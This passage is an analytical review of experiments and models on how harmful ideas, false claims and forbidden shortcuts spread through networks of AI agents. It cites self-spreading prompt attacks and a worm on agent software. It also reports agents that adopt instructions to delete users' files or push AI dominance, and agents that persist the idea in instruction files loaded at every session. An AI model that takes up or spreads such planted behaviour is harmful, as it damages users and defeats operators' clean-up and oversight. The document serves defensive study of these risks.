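No published experiment appears to have measured stifling in AI agents, where an agent that tends to pass something on does so less often after finding that others already have it. The value of α for agents is therefore unknown and could be zero.

A simple experiment could show whether an agent stifles or forgets. A researcher could give the agent a harmless trick and access to a shared board, then vary the number of posts already describing the trick from none to fifty. The researcher would count how often the agent posts the trick again. Boards with fifty posts on other subjects would show whether a full board makes the agent post less regardless of its content. If the agent posts less only where the trick is already well known, it stifles. If it stops after the same number of turns on every board, it forgets, in Nekovee and colleagues' sense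 of the word.

The closest evidence comes from groups that have to reach a decision. In a hidden-profile task, all members know some facts that favour a wrong option, and each also holds a private fact. Only the private facts together reveal the right option, so the group does well if members share those instead of discussing what everybody knows. People do this badly, and *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which groups discussed far more common than private information.

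Agents have the same trouble. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models on 65 such tasks. Groups of agents chose correctly 30% of the time, while single agents that had all the facts did so 81% of the time. On three tasks the researchers also tested people:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all facts from the start |
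|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 39% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 1% | 23% | 73% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for the agents. The agents mostly converged on the facts they had in common. More time did not reliably help, since accuracy rose until the fifteenth round but was lower after twenty. The agents could use new facts when they received them. On a larger set of 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 4% to 93% when each agent had to disclose everything it knew at the start.

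Members who lost interest in old news would behave in nearly the opposite way, so these results count somewhat against strong stifling, in people as well as in agents. But they do not measure stifling, because a fact that four members know has four chances to come up. If each member mentions any given fact with probability 0.3, a shared fact comes up 76% of the time and a private one 30%, even if nobody likes repeating things. Li and colleagues also did not tell the agents which facts the others had, and an agent cannot avoid old news without knowing that it is old. Agents might be able to work this out in principle, since some models notice when information is new. In one discussion, Gemini-2.5-Pro remarked that a colleague's point was new to it.

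Moltbook offers a cruder hint. *Agents in the Wild* reports that one comment appeared there 10,637 times word for word, so whoever posted the last few thousand copies kept going although the text was already common. But a few accounts running a fixed script could have posted all of them, in which case we would learn little about how a model decides. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply, so most commenters never learned from a reply whether their comment was news to anyone, and even an agent inclined to stifle would have had little occasion to do so.

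Designers could build stifling into agent networks. *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes that networks of agents hold back routine updates once most agents are estimated to have them, while urgent ones keep spreading. The messaging software would apply this stopping rule regardless of the model's own tendencies. The rule would cover only messages sent through the official channel, and a forbidden shortcut may well spread through another channel.

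Forgetting, by contrast, is common in agent systems. An agent stops passing on a shortcut when its task ends, when its instructions allow only one report, or when it runs out of turns. In one setting that Papadopoulos and colleagues used, each agent stopped after ten turns, regardless of what the others knew. Suppose every agent in a fleet of a thousand sends one message to a random colleague on each of ten turns, and every agent that reads about the shortcut adopts it and passes it on the same way. Once the shortcut has taken off, fewer than one agent on average never hears of it, compared with about 203 in the stifling baseline.

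Clearing an agent's context is forgetting in the other sense, and it leaves the agent open to learning the shortcut again. Stored memory works against both kinds of forgetting. If an agent writes the shortcut into a file that it reads at the start of every session, it can keep spreading the shortcut after a task ends, which means a lower δ in the rumour model. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) sets out a direct test in which researchers silence the agents that planted a false claim, leave the published articles and the other agents' memories in place, and track whether agents continue to accept the claim.

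Forgetting with a variable amount of stored memory is the better-supported guess about why agents stop passing on a behaviour, mainly because it follows from how people build and run these systems. Until somebody measures α, the results for stifling apply to agents only by analogy.

### Copies that respond alike

Rumour models treat the outcome of each contact as independent of the others. People differ in temperament and experience, so knowing that one listener rejected a rumour doesn't help much in predicting whether the next will. But copies of one AI model have the same weights and often the same instructions, so a message that works on one is likely to work on the others.

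*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how alike such copies are when they answer forecasting questions. The correlation between the errors of two agents on the same model was 0.68, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. Between agents on different models it was 0.40. The number of independent forecasters that n correlated ones are worth is

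n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. Ten copies at 0.68 are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A thousand are worth about 1.5, so adding copies brings almost no new judgement.

The same arithmetic applies to resisting a forbidden shortcut. Suppose each agent that passes on a shortcut has five readers, and tests with many different wordings show that agents take it up 40% of the time. If every reader decides independently, each source produces two new ones on average, and most wordings can spread. But it might instead be that four wordings in ten work on every copy of the agent and the other six work on none. Then six wordings in ten don't spread, and with the other four each source produces five new ones. The average is two in both cases, so a test that reports only the average can't be used to distinguish them.

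Real agents probably lie between these extremes. Two copies that read exactly the same text can still answer differently, because models usually generate text with some randomness, but they have the same probability of saying yes. Baumann and Starnini measured that probability as 0.82 for one post and at most 0.23 for the others, and it applied to every agent in the same position. Copies therefore differ most on borderline messages and least on messages that are either very persuasive or not persuasive at all. Their tasks, roles and memories also differ, which makes their responses vary more.

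The case lists from Wu and colleagues allow a rough check of whether models share weaknesses on forbidden actions. Each of the two GLM models had seven tasks in which the handoff led to harm and the direct request did not, and four of these tasks were the same for both models. DeepSeek had nine such tasks and shared only two or three with either GLM model. Related models may therefore share weaknesses, but this evidence is only suggestive, because an overlap of four or more would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

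*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls the danger monoculture collapse, in which one prompt or unusual case sets off every agent at once. Mixing models from several companies may reduce this danger less than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Those figures probably overstate how similar the models are, because each error is the gap between a forecast and the actual outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no insight or blind spot. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), an experiment on AI agents in financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated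 than two weaker models from the same company. Whether these findings carry over from forecasts and trades to forbidden shortcuts is untested.

Similarity between copies can also protect them. If one copy reliably refuses a shortcut, the others probably will too, and a developer can strengthen all of them with one change to the model or its instructions, which no public health campaign can do for a human population. Banerjee and Moghaddas moved Mistral's threshold by as much as 8.9 peers out of ten by editing a single stated belief about the source's reliability. However, their hardened agents rejected plausible claims along with implausible ones, and would presumably ignore good advice from colleagues too. The protection may also be weaker in some situations than in others. GLM-5.3 did no harm in 80% of the direct requests but in only 45% of the handoffs, and every copy of it would share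 that gap.

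## Experiments on networks of AI agents: does the shape of the network matter as predicted?

If agents followed the stifling rule, hubs would make a behaviour spread faster at first but reach fewer agents in the end, and it would not matter which agent started it. Experiments on networks of AI agents give some support to the faster early spread, hardly test the smaller final reach, and mostly contradict the prediction that the starting agent does not matter. The experiments also differ from the rumour model in ways that affect the results. In some, agents never stop passing things on, and in others they can change their minds.

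### How many agents a rumour reaches

Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) ran the closest direct test, an early one, in *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*. They spread four false rumours among agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed. One rumour was that somebody had found a living dinosaur in Yellowstone National Park. Each agent had a job, a character and a stated willingness to accept and repeat rumours. In each of 500 turns, one agent read the posts it had received, wrote a new post that went to all its neighbours, and marked each rumour as true or false.

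The researchers compared four networks. Clustering here is the average share of an agent's pairs of neighbours that are also linked to each other.

| Network | Agents | Average degree | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 7.9 | 0.08 |
| Scale-free | 100 | 7.8 | 0.16 |
| Small-world | 100 | 4.0 | 0.21 |
| Part of Facebook | 168 | 19.7 | 0.53 |

Rumours spread best on the small-world network, where up to half of the agents believed a rumour, and worst on the Facebook network. With stifling, we would expect nearly the opposite for the three smaller networks, because agents spreading a rumour on a sparse, clustered network soon meet others who already know it.

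Hu and colleagues suggest that agents with many neighbours are harder to convince because they see more varied information. The number of posts supports this. Over the run, an agent received about 20 posts from its neighbours on the small-world network, 40 on the random network and 59 on the Facebook network. In the rumour model, extra links only make a member more likely to hear the rumour, but here they also brought in other posts that made the rumour a smaller share of what an agent read. The Facebook agents also had less time, with about three turns each instead of five.

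The random and scale-free networks are the ones to compare for the effect of hubs, because they have almost the same average degree. Hu and colleagues describe both as spreading rumours less well than the small-world network, but they don't discuss any difference between the two. They also measured whether agents believed a rumour, not whether they had heard it. Every agent's instructions listed all four rumours, so in a sense every agent had heard them from the start. Some agents believed a rumour and later rejected it, which can't happen in Daley and Kendall's model.

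The experiment also provides little evidence about how fast rumours spread. The number of believers grew almost linearly, whereas the rumour model predicts exponential growth at first. But only the agent whose turn it was could change its beliefs, so a rumour could never gain more than one believer per turn.

Baumann and Starnini ran a larger test with 1,000 agents, the size of the fleet in the earlier examples. A randomly chosen fraction of the agents started by sharing a political post. The others decided whether to share it each time another of their contacts had done so. The researchers measured the smallest starting fraction at which the post reached at least half of the agents. Depending on the post, this fraction was between 5.6% and 14.7% on a scale-free network with an average degree of about 6, and between 5.9% and 20.6% on a random network with an average degree of 5.

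Posts therefore spread more easily on the network with hubs, although its slightly higher average degree may explain part of the difference. This doesn't contradict the prediction that hubs reduce the final reach under stifling, because agents in this experiment never stopped spreading a post they had shared. Their contacts could see for the rest of the run that they had shared it.

The experiment supports using mean-field equations on networks with hubs. Baumann and Starnini put the single-agent responses described earlier into such equations and closely predicted the simulated cascades, including the starting fraction at which they tipped. When they instead gave every agent the same average response, the errors were largest on the scale-free network. Good agreement was likely because the agents had no memory and knew only how many of their contacts had shared the post. Agents with memories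 and tasks may be harder to predict.

*Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (2025) also found an advantage for uneven networks. Of the networks it compared, those with power-law degree distributions spread correct information between language models most effectively. The placement of influential models also mattered, so the finding is not about network shape alone.

In small teams that share a source of information, the shape of the message network hardly affected how far a false claim spread. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, one agent promoted a false claim to five others for ten rounds. The researchers linked the six agents fully, as a tree or as two communities, but all six could always search and publish on the same simulated web. With Qwen3-8B, the share of the five that accepted the claim was 84.4% on the full network, 85.6%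 on the tree and 85.1% in two communities. For most of the other nine models, the share was also similar on all three networks. Claude Opus 5 was the main exception, with 47.2% on the full network and 33.7% in two communities.

We would expect this from the calculation for a shared board, because who can message whom matters little if every agent can find the same text. Silencing the promoter halfway through also changed acceptance by less than one percentage point in the two models tested, because its articles and the other agents' memories remained. Six agents are too few to form a realistic network with hubs, so the experiment can't show what effect hubs have where no shared source exists.

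### How quickly agents agree

The largest experiment studies how quickly agents agree on a convention, rather than how quickly a rumour spreads. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents playing the naming game. In each interaction, two linked agents each choose one of two words, such as "tall" or "short". Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions. One word usually takes over the whole population, even though agents aren't rewarded for population-wide agreement.

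Querying a live model for every choice would have cost too much, so the researchers used policies that an earlier project had extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. A policy lists the probability that the model picks each word for every possible memory. With two words and up to five remembered interactions, there are 1,365 possible memories. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the list and draws a word at random with the probability given there. The researchers tested eleven pairs of words with each model, on four kinds of network:

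| Network of 10,000 agents | Average degree | Hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 9,999 | None |
| Strongly uneven (power law with exponent 2.5) | 8.64 | Up to 100 links |
| Nearly even (power law with exponent 5) | 4.76 | Very few |
| Regular | 4 | None |

With QwQ, GPT-4o and Phi-4, agents agreed fastest on the fully connected network, followed by the strongly uneven, the nearly even and the regular network. This order was the same for every population size. The slowdown on the regular network varied a lot between word pairs. With QwQ, agreement on the regular network took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long as on the fully connected one.

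Llama departed from the order on eight of the nine word pairs on which it always reached agreement. The order was reversed for three pairs, the network made no clear difference for another three, and only the fully connected network was clearly faster for the remaining two.

The results for the other three models are consistent with hubs speeding up spreading, but they mix the effect of unevenness with the effect of density. The strongly uneven network has more than twice as many links as the regular one, with an average degree of 8.64 against 4, and extra links speed up agreement even without hubs. When Passaro and colleagues raised the degree of the regular network from 4 to 16, QwQ's largest slowdown fell from 12.2 times to at most 1.8 times. They also simulated regular networks with 8 and 10 links per agent, and comparing these directly with the uneven network would help separate the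 two effects.

Links also help for a different reason than in the rumour model, where a member with more links makes more contacts per hour. In the naming game, every network has the same number of interactions per round. Sparse networks are slow because the same neighbours keep meeting and settle on a local word that clashes with the word used elsewhere. Reshuffling all the links before every interaction typically brought agreement 14% sooner, and 45% sooner in the ten slowest cases.

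Hubs settled earlier than other agents, as they would in a rumour model, but their lead was small. An agent with few links typically needed about 1.5 times as many rounds as a hub to reach the same success rate, but the hub had taken part in about eight times as many interactions when it reached that rate as the other agent had when it did.

Agreeing on a convention differs from spreading a rumour. Every agent uses one of the two words from its first interaction, so no agent corresponds to an ignorant. Agents also never become stiflers, because they keep playing and can return to a word they dropped. When they agree, the winning word reaches nearly everyone on every network, so the experiment can't show whether hubs reduce the final reach.

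Whether agents agreed sometimes depended on the network's shape. When Llama agents chose between "young" and "old", fully connected populations of 1,000 or more never agreed, while the regular and nearly even networks always did. This effect disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the links, so it depended on agents meeting the same neighbours repeatedly. A rumour has no rival, so rumour models have no equivalent of this deadlock. The naming game is a better model for behaviour that benefits an agent only if others do the same, such as using a common code word, than for a shortcut that works for one agent alone.

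More links did not bring faster acceptance in the small teams studied in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. With the Qwen models, the last agent to accept a claim took 3.7 rounds on average in a network of two communities and 5.1 rounds in the fully connected network. The extra neighbours may have delayed acceptance by sending conflicting messages. These averages exclude agents that accepted the claim in the first round and never wavered, so they mostly describe agents that accepted it late.

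### Overturning a convention from the hubs

Passaro and colleagues also asked how many agents it takes to overturn a convention. They let a population of 10,000 settle on one word, then replaced some of the agents with committed ones, which always used the other word. They looked for the smallest share of committed agents that converted the rest in at least half of the runs.

On the strongly uneven network, the median share was about 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they sat at random positions and 35% when they had the fewest links. The order was the same on the nearly even network, but the differences were smaller.

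Most of this difference seems to come from how often the committed agents interact. In this simulation, an agent with ten times as many links takes part in ten times as many interactions. The right-hand column below gives the share of all link ends that the committed agents hold when there are just enough of them to win. Passaro and colleagues do not report this share, so it is calculated here from the degree distributions.

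| Network | Position of committed agents | Share of agents needed (median) | Share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly uneven | Hubs | 2.6% | about 16% |
| | Random | 16.0% | 16% |
| | Fewest links | 34.9% | about 17% |
| Nearly even | Hubs | 6.4% | about 13% |
| | Random | 12.8% | about 13% |
| | Fewest links | 15.4% | about 13% |

On each network, the median share of link ends that committed agents needed to overturn a convention was nearly the same wherever they sat. This suggests that hubs are powerful here because they make more contacts, in which case a cap on messages would remove most of their advantage. But individual results varied enormously. Some conventions collapsed with no committed agents, while others survived until at least 95% of the population was committed.

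The prediction that the starting point doesn't matter applies to a rumour whose seed stops spreading it soon after telling others. A committed agent never stops, so the result for committed agents is a closer guide to an attacker who controls several agents for a long time than to a single agent that finds a shortcut and tells a few other agents.

### Errors that start at the centre

Experiments with errors come closer to testing seed position. *From Spark to Fire* planted errors in teams of agents where one supervisor or manager exchanges messages with several workers. In a team built with the software LangGraph, an error planted in the supervisor affected the whole team, while one planted in a worker affected 9.7% of it. In a team built with CrewAI, errors from the manager affected 6.3 times as many agents as errors from a worker.

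In the earlier example of a coordinator and its workers, the rumour spread equally far from either starting point under stifling, because the coordinator always passed it on. Real supervisors can ignore or correct what a worker reports. If a supervisor passed on every error it accepted, a figure of 9.7% would mean that it accepted roughly one in ten of the workers' errors. This estimate is rough because the worker with the planted error may itself count as affected.

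Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, found the same pattern in networks of 100 agents. They let the agents decide how much to communicate with one another while answering questions. They then froze the network, ran five more rounds of communication and counted how many agents gave made-up answers in each round. False statements from central agents spread faster and affected more of the network, while those from agents at the edge often died out. True statements from central agents also spread better.

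These results contradict the claim that the seed's position doesn't affect reach, but they fit the idea that well-connected agents speed up the early spread. However, Zhang and Krishnamurthy stopped after five rounds, so they may have measured an early difference that would later have shrunk. The central agents often also had a different role, such as explaining answers instead of checking them, so position was not the only difference. Neither experiment compared a network that has hubs with an even one of the same density.

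On their scale-free network, Hu and colleagues started rumours either with random agents or with the best-connected ones, the hubs. Separately, they had agents post either equally often or in proportion to their number of links. All four rumours spread widely only when they started at hubs and the hubs also posted most. When they started with random agents but hubs still posted most, the dinosaur rumour could reach nearly everyone, but the others hardly spread. If all agents also posted equally often, every rumour had a limited effect.

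This matches the modified rumour model of Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues, in which the choice of seed began to matter once a few well-connected members were much more active than the rest. Hubs in Hu and colleagues' simulation had more links and also posted more often. Each post went to all of an agent's neighbours, so an agent with ten times as many links that posted ten times as often delivered a hundred times as many messages. Few real systems are likely to give hubs such a large advantage.

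### Ideas that carry instructions to spread

The agents in these experiments passed on claims, words or errors. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied the self-promoting ideas mentioned earlier, which they call mind viruses. Another language model wrote these ideas and improved them over several generations by keeping the versions that spread best.

In the first setting, six agents worked on a coding project for 30 turns each. One agent held the idea from the start and could only send messages. On the full network, it could write to all five teammates. On the other network, it could write to only one teammate, who could write to the rest, and the idea often got no further than that teammate.

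The comparison cuts the seed's links from five to one. In the stifling model this would reduce the spread only slightly. Here, though, the neighbour might refuse the idea, or accept it but promote it less eagerly than the seed, which had no other work to do. If each of the seed's attempts succeeds half the time, it alone converts an average of 2.5 of its five teammates on the full network. On the restricted network, it converts its one neighbour half the time, and the neighbour then tries to convert the other four. If each of those attempts succeeds a quarter of the time, the average total is 1/2 + 1/2 × 4 × 1/4, or one teammate.

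Some of the drop may also have occurred because the researchers had selected the ideas for spreading on the full network, where one very persuasive carrier is enough. A test with six agents and two layouts can't show how hubs affect reach in a large fleet.

The second setting was a chain. A carrier met one clean agent, and the two could exchange messages for ten turns each. If the clean agent took up the idea, it lost all memory of the conversation, kept only its files, and then met another clean agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran many such meetings at each step of the chain. For ideas that asked agents to carry out a specific action, the success rate stayed roughly constant after the second step.

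The outcome then depended largely on where the carrier had stored the idea. Some agents wrote it into a file that the system loads into their instructions at the start of every session, and others stored it elsewhere.

| Where the carrier kept the idea | Share of carriers | Next agent took it up | Carrier failed to pass it on | Next agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File loaded at the start | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
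| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Overall, about half of the meetings produced a new carrier. The number of carriers would therefore keep growing in a population where each carrier met more than two clean agents before it stopped spreading the idea or an operator reset it.

The table also provides evidence about why agents stop spreading an idea. Many carriers held the idea and never tried to pass it on. When agents had coding tasks, failures most often happened because the carrier got absorbed in project files left over from an earlier session, which counts as forgetting. This is the most direct evidence so far that agents stop for this reason, but the chain could not have produced stifling, because no carrier ever met an agent that already had the idea.

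The number of carriers could stay high while the original idea faded. In chains that carried an ideology instead of an action, agents often reworded it into something milder. They turned one message about the rights of AI systems into a general promise to take other minds seriously, and kept passing that on. The most durable ideas included an instruction to copy the text word for word. Counting how many agents a message finally reached can therefore overstate how far the original behaviour has spread.

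### Content, model and warnings

The content of the idea and the model receiving it often mattered more than the network. In the coding team, Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted benign ideas, such as a passion for protecting whales, but rejected the idea that AI systems should dominate humans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also rejected that idea, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B were susceptible to it.

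A model that resisted a harmful ideology could still take up a harmful action. In the chain, the researchers found versions of four actions that spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The actions ranged from writing a cryptocurrency advertisement into a file to deleting files from a user's home directory. The text usually presented the action as useful, such as tidying up after a previous user. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to these as Haiku 4.5, but Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers made it the first carrier. All of these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the rates may be out of date.

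Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions gave it near-total immunity. The protection held even when the researchers tried to develop new versions of the idea to get past it. In many conversations, the warned agent also persuaded the carrier to delete the idea from the carrier's files. This resembles the model of rumour scotching described earlier.

More general advice worked far less well in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. Reminding agents to think independently and judge the evidence lowered acceptance of false claims only from 84.4% to 79.7%. Sending every agent a correction of the specific claim after it had spread lowered acceptance to 27.8%. A false claim is probably harder to recognise than a message that asks to be copied. A forbidden shortcut might look like neither, since it could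 arrive as an ordinary tip from another agent, with no request to pass it on.

Ideas also spread less well through a crowded channel. When Papadopoulos and colleagues made their carriers post on a simulated social network instead of writing directly to one agent, the ideas that spread by text alone died out. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages. Unrelated posts also drew attention away from the carriers' posts, as seems to have happened to the rumours on Hu and colleagues' denser networks. Papadopoulos and colleagues got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding a conventional computer virus, an install script that overwrote the agent's instruction file. The next agent then only had to run the script and did not have to be persuaded of the idea.

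## Published forecasts of spread among AI agents and what they assume about the network

Running thousands of live agents is expensive, so several groups have used epidemic equations to forecast how far harmful behaviour would spread in a large population. Most of these forecasts assume that agents are evenly connected and recover at a fixed rate. Hubs would make the early spread faster than these forecasts suggest. None of the forecasts includes stifling, which could halve the number of agents eventually affected.

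### A million agents in random pairs

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early and widely cited forecast, simulated up to a million agents running LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that handles text and images. In each round the agents split into random pairs, and one agent in each pair asked the other a question. Only the agent asking could pass on harmful content. Harmful content that started in one agent reached nearly all of the million after 27 to 31 rounds.

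Let c be the share of agents that carry the content, b the chance that a carrier passes it to a clean partner when asking, and g the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. Then

dc/dt = b · c · (1 − c)/2 − g · c.

The first term is halved because only half of the agents ask in any round. If b is above 2g, the share settles at 1 − 2g/b, which is 75% for b = 0.8 and g = 0.1. Otherwise the content dies out. The time it needs to spread grows with the logarithm of the population, so with b = 1 and g = 0, spreading through a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than spreading through a million.

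This model has no hubs, because any agent can meet any other and each has exactly one partner per round. The rapid spread also depended on software that stored and retrieved the content automatically. As Papadopoulos and colleagues point out, no agent had to be persuaded of anything. They call the risk from ideas that must persuade agents "real but currently limited", but add that larger and more capable systems may strain today's protections more.

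### The reproduction number

Wu and colleagues set out the most general version of these forecasts. For identical agents, their reproduction number is

R₀ = d · q,

where d is the number of handoffs an affected agent makes before it recovers or somebody resets it, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the behaviour. Suppose an affected agent hands on work three times an hour and stays affected for half an hour, so that d is 1.5. If 40% of recipients adopt the behaviour, R₀ is 0.6. The expected number of affected agents, including the first, is then 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, or 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

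In Wu and colleagues' handoff tests, 40 to 95% of runs ended in harm. If q were in that range, R₀ would exceed 1 once d passed a threshold between 1.1 and 2.5 handoffs, depending on q. But they warn against estimating R₀ from these tests, which did not measure d.

R₀ also does not measure how often outbreaks start. If each decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a new deviation, a thousand copies of an agent making 200 decisions each have an 86% chance of producing at least one. This assumes the decisions are independent, but copies with the same model and instructions may go wrong together. Training that makes new deviations rarer leaves R₀ unchanged unless it also makes agents less willing to copy one another.

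### When agents differ

Wu and colleagues use a matrix, K, instead of a single product because some agents make more handoffs than others and some are harder to convince. Each entry gives the average number of agents of one type that an affected agent of another type affects. R₀ is the largest eigenvalue of K, the factor by which a suitable mix of affected agents grows or shrinks at each step.

Suppose each affected coordinator hands work to nine workers, who adopt the behaviour 40% of the time. Each affected worker reports to one coordinator, who adopts it 10% of the time.

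| | From one affected worker | From one affected coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Newly affected workers | 0 | 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 |
| Newly affected coordinators | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0 |

Six affected workers and one affected coordinator together affect 3.6 more workers and 0.6 more coordinators. The ratio of workers to coordinators is unchanged and the group is 60% of its previous size, so R₀ is 0.6 and the outbreak dies out, even though an affected coordinator directly affects 3.6 others.

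When R₀ is below 1, the same entries determine the expected cascade size, which is W if the seed is a worker and C if it is a coordinator. Here W = 1 + 0.1C and C = 1 + 3.6W, so W = 1.7 and C = 7.2. The formula for identical agents would give 2.5 in both cases. If coordinators adopted the behaviour more than 28% of the time, R₀ would rise above 1 and a large outbreak would become possible.

The matrix can also represent hubs if its types group agents by their number of links. When agents make contact along every link, R₀ is the expected number of adoptions per link times E[k²]/E[k], the ratio that sets early growth in the rumour model.

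### A projection for 40,000 agents

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, software for running personal AI agents that had about 40,000 active installations. The attack succeeded in 40 to 84% of trials, depending on the model. They projected its spread on an even network, assuming that each affected agent contacts five peers per interaction cycle. Each affected agent would then cause between 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 and 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new cases per cycle.

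Their charts label these figures R₀, but they count new cases in one cycle, not over the whole time an agent stays affected. Operators in the projection clean only 5% of affected agents per cycle, so an agent stays affected for about 20 cycles. Zhang and colleagues put the reproduction number over that whole period at 21 to 32. (This is less than 20 times the per-cycle figures because their equations let new cases begin affecting others within the same cycle.)

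Cleaned agents can be affected again, so the outbreak settles at 95 to 97% of installations. With the most susceptible model, it nearly reaches that level in seven or eight cycles. If operators clean half of the affected agents per cycle, it settles at 37 to 58%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent clean-up alone cannot prevent a widespread outbreak. By their equations, though, the outbreak would die out if operators cleaned more than 67% of affected agents per cycle for the least susceptible model, or 81% for the most susceptible.

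The projection may also understate the spread, because a trial counted as a success only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and passed the attack on. Some agents passed it on without carrying out the action. Counting every agent that passed it on gives rates of 55 to 95%, or 2.8 to 4.8 new cases per cycle.

Hubs would change early growth much more. Suppose the average agent still has five links, but the network is scale-free with an exponent of 3. The smallest degree is then 2.5 and the largest hub has around 500 links. E[k²]/E[k] is about (2.5/2) · ln 40,000, or 13.2.

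| Network with average degree 5 | E[k²]/E[k] | New cases per cycle, least susceptible model | New cases per cycle, most susceptible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Random graph | 6 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Scale-free | 13.2 | 5.3 | 11.1 |

With the least susceptible model, the attack would reach 1% of installations after about 3.3 cycles instead of 5.7. Solving the corresponding equations by degree gives a final level of about 94% instead of 95%. With half of the affected agents cleaned per cycle, the final level is about 40% instead of 37% for the least susceptible model and about 55% instead of 58% for the most susceptible. An operator who relied on the original projection would therefore be roughly right about the damage but would have less time to react than expected.

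### Limits on how many messages an agent sends

This recalculation assumes that agents with more links make more contacts. If every agent makes the same total number of contacts, the reproduction number does not depend on the shape of the network, as in the epidemic model of Yang and colleagues. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) proves this for a model of AI agents. The original range of 2.0 to 4.2 would then be unchanged. But OpenClaw agents often write in shared channels, where one post can reach everybody present, so their contacts probably increase with their links.

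Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents and counted an outbreak when at least seven became affected. When each link carried a fixed amount of contact and the chance of adoption was two-thirds, the probability of an outbreak rose from 27% with 16 links per agent to 58% with 30. It stayed between 16% and 28% at every density they tried when each sender's total contact was fixed instead.

They also ran six copies of grok-4.3 on 36 invented tasks, with one copy spreading a false answer. That copy convinced an average of 0.67 neighbours when it had two links, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. Each time, a third of the exposed neighbours adopted the answer, so extra links mattered only because they exposed more agents. But the instructions told each agent how reliable its own source and its neighbour's report were, and the model followed those ratings in all 420 decisions. The test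 therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how readily agents believe one another when they aren't given such ratings.

Agents also use their links to check answers, so cutting links makes those checks less reliable. In one example by Niu and colleagues, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time, and an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. If a third of exposures lead to adoption, an even network can have up to 24 links per agent before errors start to multiply. If two thirds do, no network can reach 90% accuracy and also keep errors from multiplying. The calculation assumes independent errors, so copies of one model would gain less from voting than calculated.

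### Measured spread among simulated assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) provides measurements to compare with these projections. The researchers simulated groups of people who each had an AI assistant. The assistants never talked to one another, but they read and wrote documents that their users exchanged. In the largest simulations, 30 assistants worked for up to 60 time steps, and unwanted content started in three documents. The researchers ran three such groups with each of four models.

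| Model | Reproduction number, steps 0–15 | Reproduction number, steps 16–30 | Assistants finally affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 90–100% |

The researchers attribute the later fall to the shrinking number of clean assistants, so the fall is not evidence of stifling. The early figures are based on only 19 to 30 affected assistants per model. One Kimi assistant affected 19 others, and without it Kimi's early figure would be about 1.4.

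Transmission was very uneven. Of all affected assistants, 53% affected nobody else, while the 20% that affected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. This was partly because assistants affected near the end had little time to affect others. Among those affected in the first 30 steps, 43% still affected nobody and the top 20% caused 62% of transmissions. Luna was the exception, with no assistant affecting more than three others. In 10 of the 12 runs, more than half of the affected assistants traced back to just one of the three starting points, so an average reproduction number is a poor guide to what one introduction will do.

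Position in the network influenced when an assistant became affected but had little effect on whether it did. Assistants whose documents had more readers tended to be affected earlier, mainly because they also acted earlier and more often. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others were eventually affected. Position also influenced onward spread, and the three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. This fits the early part of a hub's role in the rumour model, but the later part, in which hubs stop spreading the rumour and help block it, does not appear in these results.

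The researchers also ran 36 smaller groups of 3 to 12 assistants. Across all models, none of the network's density, clustering or average number of links predicted how many assistants became affected. Which documents the content happened to enter and who read them mattered more.

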